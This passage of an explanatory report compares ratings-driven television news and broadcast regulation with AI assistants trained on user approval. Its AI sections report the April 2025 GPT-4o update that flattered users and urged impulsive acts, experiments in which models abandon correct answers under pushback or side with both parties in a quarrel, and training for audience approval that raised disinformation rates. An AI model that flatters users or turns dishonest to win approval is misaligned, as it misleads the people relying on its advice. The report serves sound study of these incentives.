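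During economic segments, more viewers left for entertainment or switched off than during cultural ones, but fewer left for rival news channels. Cultural coverage was therefore better at winning people who would otherwise watch no news (which Noy and Rao call *mobilizing*), while economic coverage was better at winning those who would otherwise watch a competitor's news (*poaching*).

A channel values all new viewers equally, but a politician gains more by taking a voter from an opponent than by winning someone who would not have voted. Suppose a cultural message would win 300 people who would otherwise take no part, while an economic message would win 200 people from a rival. The channel prefers the cultural message because it brings the larger audience. The politician prefers the economic message because taking 200 votes from an opponent improves the margin by 400. Noy and Rao estimate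 that if news outlets had the same aim as politicians, 40% of the gap between their content would close, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war*, so the rest must have other causes.

If mobilizing is the reason, cultural coverage should help cable most when its potential viewers are watching entertainment. Noy and Rao found that cable gained most from cultural coverage when the broadcast networks were showing the least news. Cable's coverage was also most cultural at those times. Survey data from the 1990s also fit this explanation, since the first viewers of Fox News and MSNBC came disproportionately from groups that had watched entertainment rather than news.

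Cable producers could see much of this for themselves. Rao told Grossmann (2025), in *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, that Fox News hosts and producers would review the previous day's programme with ratings analysts, minute by minute, to see what made viewers switch on or off. They therefore had better evidence of what viewers wanted than the local journalists who believed that crime and accidents drew audiences.

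None of this shows that cultural coverage is bad for viewers. Crime and immigration affect people's lives, and someone who would otherwise have watched a sitcom may learn something about them. Noy and Rao are concerned that competition for attention favours the most engaging subjects over the most important ones. Their concern depends on a judgement about which subjects are important, which cannot be made from viewing data alone.

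### What cable news did to voters and politicians

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers affected. Simply comparing the opinions of people who watch a lot of cable news with those of people who don't would show little about its effects, because the two groups differ to begin with. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used the channel numbers that American cable systems gave Fox News, which varied from place to place largely for reasons unrelated to local politics. People flicking through the channels are more likely to stop at a low number, so they watched slightly more Fox News in places where its number was low. Martin and Yurukoglu could therefore treat the channel number almost like a random draw and compare how places voted.

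Noy and Rao applied the same idea to Fox News and MSNBC. They estimated how much extra viewing came from a lower channel number, then tested whether it changed what people named as the country's most important problem or what local candidates put in their advertisements. They adjusted for local characteristics including income, unemployment, education and race. Where people watched more cable news because of the channel numbers, voters gave more weight to cultural issues and candidates ran more advertisements about them.

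Noy and Rao also roughly estimated what would have happened nationally without the two channels. The table shows the lead of economic issues over cultural ones, in percentage points.

| | 2000 | 2022 | 2022 without Fox News | 2022 without MSNBC | 2022 without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems voters named as most important | 29 | 20 | 28 | 22 | 29 |
| Campaign advertisements | 65 | 13 | 49 | 44 | 62 |

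By this calculation, the two channels explain 106% of the change among voters and 93% of the change in advertisements. A figure above 100% means that voters would have moved slightly towards economic issues without the channels. But in December 2025 Rao told Grossmann that cable news explained around a third of both changes since 1996. The two sets of estimates cover different periods, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on either.

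Both estimates extrapolate a long way. A channel's number in the cable lineup changes how much people watch it only slightly, and the estimates use those small differences to predict what would happen if whole channels disappeared. There is good evidence that cable news pushed voters and candidates towards cultural issues, but the size of the national effect is very uncertain.

Politicians may also have had their own reasons to campaign on culture. Kellogg Insight's *why politicians keep campaigning on culture* describes a model in which most voters want moderate economic policies but cannot be sure what a candidate will do. Candidates take strong, visible positions on culture to suggest that they care about culture rather than some radical economic plan. This could explain part of the rise in cultural campaigning independently of television. It does not explain why advertisements changed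 more where cable news had lower channel numbers, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Ratings or the owner's politics?

Competition for ratings does not fully explain what a commercial channel broadcasts. Martin and Yurukoglu used viewing data to estimate which political position would have given Fox News its largest audience, and found that the channel's actual position was further from the centre. Its owners may have accepted a smaller audience in return for political influence, or its managers may have misjudged the market. Martin and Yurukoglu cite earlier research in which owners' politics had little effect on the slant of American newspapers, but there are too few cable news channels to run the same test on them.

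Ratings do not force every channel to be partisan, since other channels that sell advertising are much less partisan than Fox News. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) scored coverage from 2013 to 2025 on a scale with 50 as neutral. More than 90% of Fox News content scored below 40 or above 60, compared with about 55% at MSNBC and 30% at CNN, while the broadcast networks stayed close to neutral. Ratings may still explain part of Fox News's partisanship, because a channel with a mostly conservative audience loses little by offending Democrats.

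Partisan news may not always be the best way to get ratings. *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (2023) found that cable news lost much of its audience after an election, while broadcast news had no similar drop and still had more viewers than cable in 2023. It concluded that a partisan style helps in turbulent times but becomes a handicap when the news is dull. That conclusion rests on the timing of the changes, though, and cable and broadcast news differ in more than partisanship.

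Studies using channel numbers have found that Fox News influenced more than its viewers' votes. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, studied its role in the Tea Party, the conservative Republican movement that began in 2009. Exposure to Fox News did not noticeably increase the size of the movement's early rallies, but it later raised donations and primary votes for Tea Party candidates. Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2022), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, found that local newspapers became more like Fox News where more people watched it, even in articles by their own staff. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) studied elections from 2000 to 2020 and estimated larger effects on voting than Martin and Yurukoglu had.

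These causal estimates measure what Fox News did, but not how much of it Fox News would have done for ratings alone. Noy and Rao's work comes closer to isolating ratings, because Fox News and MSNBC both gained viewers from cultural coverage despite their opposing politics. The researchers had expected the two channels to concentrate on different issues, but found a similar mix. For example, Fox News would argue that the police were being treated unfairly, and MSNBC would attack Fox News for its coverage of a supposed war on Christmas. Owners' politics may better explain which side a channel took than which subjects it chose.

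### Violence and light entertainment

Competition for ratings can also produce programmes that harm people whom neither the channel nor the advertiser has to consider. In *Channeling Violence* (1998), Hamilton found that adults aged 18 to 34 were the heaviest viewers of violent programmes. Advertisers pay extra to reach them, so a violent film can earn more than a gentler one with the same number of viewers. Children may watch it too, and if some become more aggressive, their families and victims suffer. Hamilton compared this harm to pollution from a factory. His evidence on audiences and advertising explains why channels showed violence, but the claim that it causes harm depends on separate research into how television affects children.

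Evidence on the long-term effects of light entertainment comes from Italy. Berlusconi's private network, later called Mediaset, spread across the country in the early 1980s with cartoons, films, quiz shows and sport. Some towns received it several years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) uses differences in timing and signal strength to compare otherwise similar places. In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in places that had received the channels early, and the effect lasted for five elections.

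Berlusconi's politics cannot easily explain how this effect began, because in those early years the network had no national news programmes and he was not yet a politician. Durante and colleagues found the largest effects among people who had been children or already fairly old when the channels arrived. Those exposed as children did worse in literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less active in civic life. They also became more receptive to populism in general, and in 2013 many supported the Five Star Movement, a rival populist party. Older viewers seem to have become attached to the channels for their entertainment, kept watching after they began to carry news favourable to Berlusconi, and been influenced by both.

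The Italian results are much better evidence of harm than the correlations between viewing and life satisfaction. They are compatible with Chadi and Hoffmann's finding that commercial television made West Germans more satisfied. That study measured how adults felt over a few years, while the Italian effects on children appeared in test scores and votes decades later. A child who watched cartoons instead of reading may have enjoyed them, and neither the ratings nor a satisfaction survey at the time would have shown what the child was missing.

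## What happens when AI assistants are trained on user approval?

The evidence about AI assistants covers months, compared with decades for television. But researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering assistant or a frank one, which is much harder to do with television channels. One developer has also published an account of what went wrong after it added user approval to a model's training.

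### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

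In an invented example, a user wants to quit a job on impulse. The primary signal scores a careful answer one point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If clicks have 10% of the weight, the careful answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If clicks have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training makes flattering answers more common. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

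The new version did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

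OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal checks had convinced the company that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

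In that account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. A few days later, it promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

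Both accounts come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot use them to separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. But they show that good A/B results are weak evidence that a model serves its users. People liked the new version when they tried it, yet within days their feedback helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Researchers had suspected for years that training on human approval encourages sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. The assistants dropped correct answers when users challenged them, and praised work more if the user claimed to have written it. Sharma and colleagues also found that human raters can prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

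Most early research tested models without asking users what they thought, though newer experiments do ask them. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the work they reviewed measured how people perceived the answers.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One version put accuracy first while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They first tested all four without real users. They asked general-knowledge questions, then used a separate set on which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They also described the same quarrel from each person's side and counted how often the model told both people they were not in the wrong.

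| Instructions | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated pushback | Sided with both people in a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions greatly changed whether the model stuck to a correct answer, though they hardly changed the model's knowledge. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. People rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version with no instructions.

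However, neither sycophantic version scored measurably higher on approval than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. A developer who made this model strongly sycophantic would have lost most of its accuracy under pressure without making it more popular.

The experiment does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy tests and the ratings came from different conversations. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the design cannot separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. If tone was the main problem, a developer might be able to make a frank assistant popular by having it speak more kindly.

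In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

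These people had tried the alternatives, so their choice is hard to dismiss as an impulse. Choosing a sympathetic listener when you want one is not obviously a mistake. But a developer who saw only the choice could easily take it as a sign that the advice was better.

### When raters do not reward agreement

The other 45% in that study chose the neutral or challenging assistant, and data from raters is mixed too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three public datasets of people's choices between answers. They used a model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

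In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The difference of 10.6 percentage points measures how strongly raters favoured agreement.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
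|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that ranks models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Visitors to Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, strongly favouring answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals or relationships. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted such claims. They were also 7.7 points less likely to choose an agreeable answer when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

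The datasets contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not be the only cause of the contrast. Still, it is evidence that people don't always reward flattery. It also suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy by changing who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they cannot say how much sycophancy each would produce.

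A model can become more sycophantic even when no human rates its answers. Developers often have another model rate them against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write such criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

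They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on each set of criteria, and again on criteria that favoured the opposite value. The models trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. For 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. A developer who stopped using thumbs-up data could therefore still train a sycophantic model if the training criteria described kindness badly.

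### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up an experiment closer to competition for ratings. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the models on the versions most of the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A separate model then checked the texts for falsehoods and other harms.

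El and Zou measured five kinds of harm for two models and two training methods. The rate of harm rose in 18 of the 20 cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training with the variant. The trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts.

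Popularity and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches attracted almost no extra customers, but the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. The absolute rates of deception stayed low, and larger models might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that training a model for popularity can make it more dishonest even when nobody asks it to be.

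### What agreeable advice does to people

Users may want an assistant to take their side and still be worse off for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss interpersonal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to try to repair the conflict. This may be because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

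People also rated the sycophantic answers higher for quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who tracked approval and return visits would therefore count advice that discouraged reconciliation as an improvement. As with violent television, the harm falls partly on an outsider, in this case the other person in the quarrel, who might have received an apology and does not appear in the developer's data.

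In a later experiment with 1,099 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. They measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, and their neutral assistant took no side, whereas an ordinary or critical assistant may challenge the user. The harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the lack of any challenge.

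Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where bad advice could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral assistant. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, which seems to have made human company slightly less satisfying by comparison.

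Random assignment gives this result a firmer basis than the surveys that linked heavy television viewing to lower life satisfaction. But the effect is small, self-reported and measured over only three weeks, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, so the concern isn't limited to an obviously vulnerable group. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small average effect could matter, though nobody yet knows whether it grows or fades over the years.

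### Who pays for assistants in late 2026

Companies have mostly funded AI assistants through subscriptions and business customers, not advertising. That began to change in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its $8-a-month subscription. Its more expensive plans would have no ads.

Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements appear in a labelled space below an answer and do not influence the answer. Advertisers do not see conversations, and no advertisements appear near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI also says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

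OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. By then ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure projects an unusually busy shopping period over a whole year, so that rate may not last.

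Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, which would make advertising roughly 4 to 6% of the total. But revenue had barely risen in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI now wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users. This gives the company more reason to expand advertising.

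Subscriptions and advertising create different incentives. Every extra answer costs an assistant's maker money in computing power, while an extra television viewer adds no such cost for a broadcaster. With a flat monthly fee, the most profitable subscriber keeps paying and asks little. The company therefore has little reason to make conversations longer but a strong reason to make people want to renew, which flattery may help it do.

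More conversations give an AI company more places to show advertisements, but some conversations are worth far more than others because an advertiser will pay more to reach someone choosing a hotel than someone chatting about their day. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages and then holds an auction among advertisers. The company may therefore be tempted to steer people towards buying things, which OpenAI's policy on answers rules out.

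Users can avoid the advertisements by paying for a higher plan. OpenAI also lets free users turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. Viewers of free commercial television rarely had such a choice.

OpenAI's policy is clear, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the company follows it. *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an explainer on an anonymous website, notes that users can see that an advertisement is separate from an answer but cannot see what shaped the answer. It also describes an essay by a former OpenAI employee who resigned over the advertisements. The former employee does not accuse the company of slanting answers now, but argues that the business model will create pressure to compromise later. There is no good outside evidence that advertisers do or do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

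Sycophancy could return even if OpenAI keeps every promise in the policy. The April 2025 update came before ChatGPT had advertisements, and OpenAI traced the update's failure partly to thumbs-up clicks, not to any attempt to increase the time users spent on ChatGPT.

### How far is an assistant like a television channel?

A television programme gives every viewer the same advice, so a presenter cannot tell each of two quarrelling sisters that she is right. An assistant can, because it talks to them separately. Naveed and Fain found that their ordinary model sided with both people in a quarter of the conflicts they tested. Critics and rival channels can also watch a programme and object to it, but usually only the user sees an assistant's answer. Speaking to one person at a time helps people with unusual interests, but it makes flattery easier to give and harder to notice.

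An assistant also adapts during a conversation. Many models will change a correct answer if a user keeps objecting, whereas a weather forecaster does not change the forecast because a viewer dislikes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. People who resist correction are therefore less likely to get it. But unlike television viewers, users who want criticism can ask for it.

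Memory makes sycophancy worse in most models researchers have tested. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can probably avoid much of it. The users were synthetic, and real memories are patchier than these profiles. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

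Unlike most television, assistants do practical work, which should make the problem smaller. If an assistant praises faulty code, the code still fails. People who pay for working code have a reason to stop using an assistant that only flatters them, and their employers have a stronger one.

This protection is weaker when users cannot easily judge the result. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions, so users could not have judged from the quality of their emails which version was more reliable. Personal advice is even harder to judge, because the results come late and nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that far more people were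 using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

An update can also reach every user within a day or two, whereas no television network could change the manner of all its presenters overnight for 500 million people. The same central control let OpenAI restore the old version in about 24 hours, so mistakes spread faster but are easier to reverse.

Assistants leave full records, which could make their effects much easier to study. A developer can give two versions of a model the same message and compare the answers, or look back at what a model told a user before the user made a bad decision. Researchers needed decades of votes and test scores to find the effects of Berlusconi's channels on children, while OpenAI published a diagnosis of its update a week after release. But conversations with assistants are private, so outside researchers mostly have to rely on volunteers and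 simulated users, whereas Noy and Rao could study more than 50 years of public news broadcasts without having worked at a network. The companies that hold the conversations can use them for training and to select advertisements.

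## Did general duties of fairness and public interest improve American broadcasting?

American law has required broadcasters to serve the public since 1927, and regulators derived the Fairness Doctrine from that duty in 1949. Both duties were very general. Regulators could enforce them by taking away a station's licence, but they hardly ever did. There is little evidence that either duty raised the overall standard of programmes, though the Fairness Doctrine won airtime for some groups that could not have paid for it.

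### A licence to serve the public

Two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other. The Radio Act of 1927 therefore allowed only licence holders to broadcast and set up a commission to choose them. The Communications Act of 1934 passed the job to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Both laws required licences to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", but neither defined the phrase. They also forbade the regulator to censor programmes.

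Licence renewal was supposed to help enforce the public interest duty. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) describes renewal as the basis of the FCC's power, because a station that had served the public badly could lose its frequency to another applicant. Licences lasted six months at first and three years by 1946.

Regulators read the phrase "public interest" in contradictory ways. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, recall that in 1929 regulators refused to let a trade-union station in Chicago expand because it served one class of listener. In the early 1940s the FCC told a Boston station that broadcasters must not air editorials, but in 1949 it encouraged broadcasters to air them.

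### Promises that stations did not keep

The FCC made its first serious attempt to say what it expected of broadcasters in *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees* (1946), usually called the Blue Book. The FCC's chairman had admitted a year earlier that the commission renewed licences automatically, partly for lack of staff, even when a station had broken most of its promises, and the Blue Book gave examples.

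In 1932 the company behind KIEV, a planned station in Glendale, California, promised to give a third of its airtime to educational and semi-educational programmes. The promise persuaded regulators, who halved the hours of a Las Vegas station to make room for KIEV. In December 1938 inspectors recorded 36 hours of the station's output over three days. They found 721 commercial announcements and only 23 minutes of material other than advertisements and records. The FCC renewed the licence in 1940, "with some reluctance", because the station had begun to improve. In one week of 1944, recorded music filled more than 88% of its programme time.

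WTOL in Toledo, Ohio, won permission to broadcast in the evenings by promising that 84% of its programmes after six o'clock would use live performers and speakers. Five years later the figure was 13.7%. In the week the FCC examined, the only unsponsored local live programmes after six were ten minutes of bowling scores and ten minutes of sports news.

The Blue Book said that the FCC would look at four things before renewing a licence:

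- programmes without sponsors
- local live programmes
- discussion of public issues
- whether the station carried too much advertising

The FCC's Blue Book asked stations for a "reasonable" amount of unsponsored programming, local live programming and discussion of public issues but set no minimum, so a station owner could not tell whether two hours of discussion a week was enough. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' article on the Blue Book, the report started a lasting controversy over how far the FCC should supervise stations.

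In a speech in May 1961, Newton Minow, the FCC's new chairman, told station owners that if they watched their own channels for a whole day they would see "a vast wasteland", and warned them that licence renewal would no longer be automatic. The networks showed more documentaries in the early 1960s, but the increase had begun before the speech, after scandals over rigged quiz shows damaged their reputation. The speech made poor programmes a public issue but gave stations no clearer standard to meet.

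### The two duties of the Fairness Doctrine

The Fairness Doctrine more specifically required a station to cover controversial issues that mattered to its community and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The separate "equal time" rule covers only candidates for office. Under the Fairness Doctrine, stations did not have to give each side the same number of minutes, and they could choose the speakers and the format. But if a station sold time to one side and nobody would pay to present the other, the station had to provide the time free, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* explains.

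The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring stations. A viewer had to complain to the station first, then give the FCC enough evidence to suggest a violation, before the FCC would ask the station to explain itself. FCC staff compared recordings with local newspapers to decide whether an issue was controversial, and sometimes timed each side with a stopwatch. If the station lost, the FCC usually ordered it to broadcast more of the neglected view. It could also refuse to renew the licence.

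The FCC received 6,787 inquiries and complaints about the fairness doctrine in 1984, according to its *Fairness Report* (1985), and asked stations to respond to only a small number. But a station that had to respond could spend a lot of time and money even if it won. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a plan to borrow money for a world's fair. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months. By then it had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and about 480 hours of staff time. The city's three television stations together made $494,000 in profit in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on private pensions.

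Nearly all complaints concerned the duty to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The FCC upheld only one complaint that a station had failed to cover an important issue at all. A station could therefore reduce its risk by covering as little controversy as possible.

A small risk can change a station's decision. Suppose a discussion programme would earn a station an extra $400 but has a 1% chance of leading to a complaint that costs $20,000 to fight, which is an expected cost of $200. A one in 20,000 chance of losing a licence worth $5 million adds another $250. The station would almost certainly keep its licence, but it would lose $50 on average by airing the programme, while playing records instead would risk almost nothing.

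### Did stations avoid controversy?

Many broadcasters told the FCC that the fairness doctrine led them to avoid controversial subjects. One station in southern California dropped a series on religious cults because of the likely cost of defending the broadcast. Another decided not to air a paid programme on the nuclear arms race. Defenders of the doctrine replied that these broadcasters wanted it abolished and so had a motive to exaggerate, and that the main trade association had produced only 45 examples from the whole industry.

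The testimony of groups that supported the doctrine is harder to dismiss. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners use the doctrine, described a Californian campaign for a deposit on drinks bottles. When the drinks industry began advertising against the proposal, the campaigners wrote to all 500 stations in the state to ask for free time to reply. They urged stations to avoid this obligation by refusing to sell the industry any airtime. Fewer than a third of the stations sold it any. The National Rifle Association also wanted to keep the doctrine but complained that stations refused its advertisements for fear of having to give its opponents free time.

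Politicians used the doctrine in the same way. Hazlett and Sosa describe a Democratic campaign against right-wing radio before the 1964 election, which sent stations 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free airtime. The campaign put more opposing views on air, which was the doctrine's purpose, but one of the officials involved later said the aim was to make right-wing programmes too expensive to continue. Richard Nixon's staff later threatened the television networks with fairness complaints, and his allies challenged the licences of stations owned by the Washington Post.

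The FCC once refused to renew a licence partly because of the fairness doctrine. WXUR, a religious station near Philadelphia, broadcast a lot of controversial material, and an FCC hearing examiner found its range of opinion remarkable. The commission decided in 1970 that the station had not been balanced, because guests who disagreed with its presenters had to speak in a hostile setting. An appeals court upheld the decision on other grounds. In its 1985 report, the FCC admitted that the decision had reduced debate on air.

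### The end of the doctrine

The Supreme Court had upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, but by 1985 the FCC believed that it discouraged the debate it was meant to encourage. The commission kept it because Congress might already have made it law, but a federal court decided in 1986 that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to do so, which President Reagan vetoed. In August 1987 the commission abolished the doctrine by four votes to none while ruling on a complaint against a television station in Syracuse, New York.

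According to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*, some members of Reagan's own administration wanted to keep the doctrine because they thought it was the only thing stopping broadcast journalists from harshly attacking the president's policies. If they were right, the doctrine was restraining criticism of the government.

An appeals court let the repeal of the fairness doctrine stand without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. Two related rules survived until 2000 (Magarian, 2012). One gave people a right to reply to personal attacks, and the other gave candidates a right to reply when a station endorsed an opponent.

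### What happened to radio

Repeal let researchers examine whether the doctrine had discouraged talk about public affairs. In 1997 the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa published a study of the formats that American radio stations reported each year, and their 1998 article gives the main figures. They counted news, talk and public affairs as informational formats.

| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
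|---|---|---|
| AM, informational | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, informational | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Most of the change on AM came after repeal. The informational share rose by about 2.4 percentage points in the 12 years to 1987, then by 20.9 points in the next eight. Hazlett and Sosa found this break in the trend statistically significant. They concluded that the threat of complaints and free replies had discouraged stations from airing controversial programmes, and that stations offered more of them once repeal removed that threat.

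The main rival explanation is that music was moving to FM, which has better sound. FM overtook AM in listening in 1979, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. The doctrine applied equally to both bands, yet informational formats grew much less on FM. Formats that were neither music nor information, such as religious and foreign-language programmes, also grew on AM, from about 5% to 21%, so AM stations were clearly looking for many kinds of replacement for music.

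Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM was better suited to talk, and argue that repeal let stations take advantage of this. The timing partly supports them, since AM had been losing listeners for years before talk took off. But other things changed in the late 1980s too. Satellites had made it cheap to send one live programme to hundreds of stations, which could fill their afternoons without paying their own presenters. The conservative host Rush Limbaugh began a national show in August 1988, a year after repeal, and its success gave other stations a format to copy. Because repeal took effect everywhere at once, there is no group of American stations that kept the doctrine to compare with the rest. Repeal probably helped talk radio grow, but the figures are not enough to tell by how much.

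Hazlett and Sosa's figures are also a poor measure of the quality or balance of what listeners heard. A station with one angry host all day counts the same as a station that invites every side. The data include only formats that a station broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. Until 1981 the FCC expected AM stations to devote 8% of their time to news, talk and public affairs, or about ten hours a week for a station on air 18 hours a day. Hazlett and Sosa found that dropping this guideline had little effect, but a music station could have cancelled all ten hours without changing their figures.

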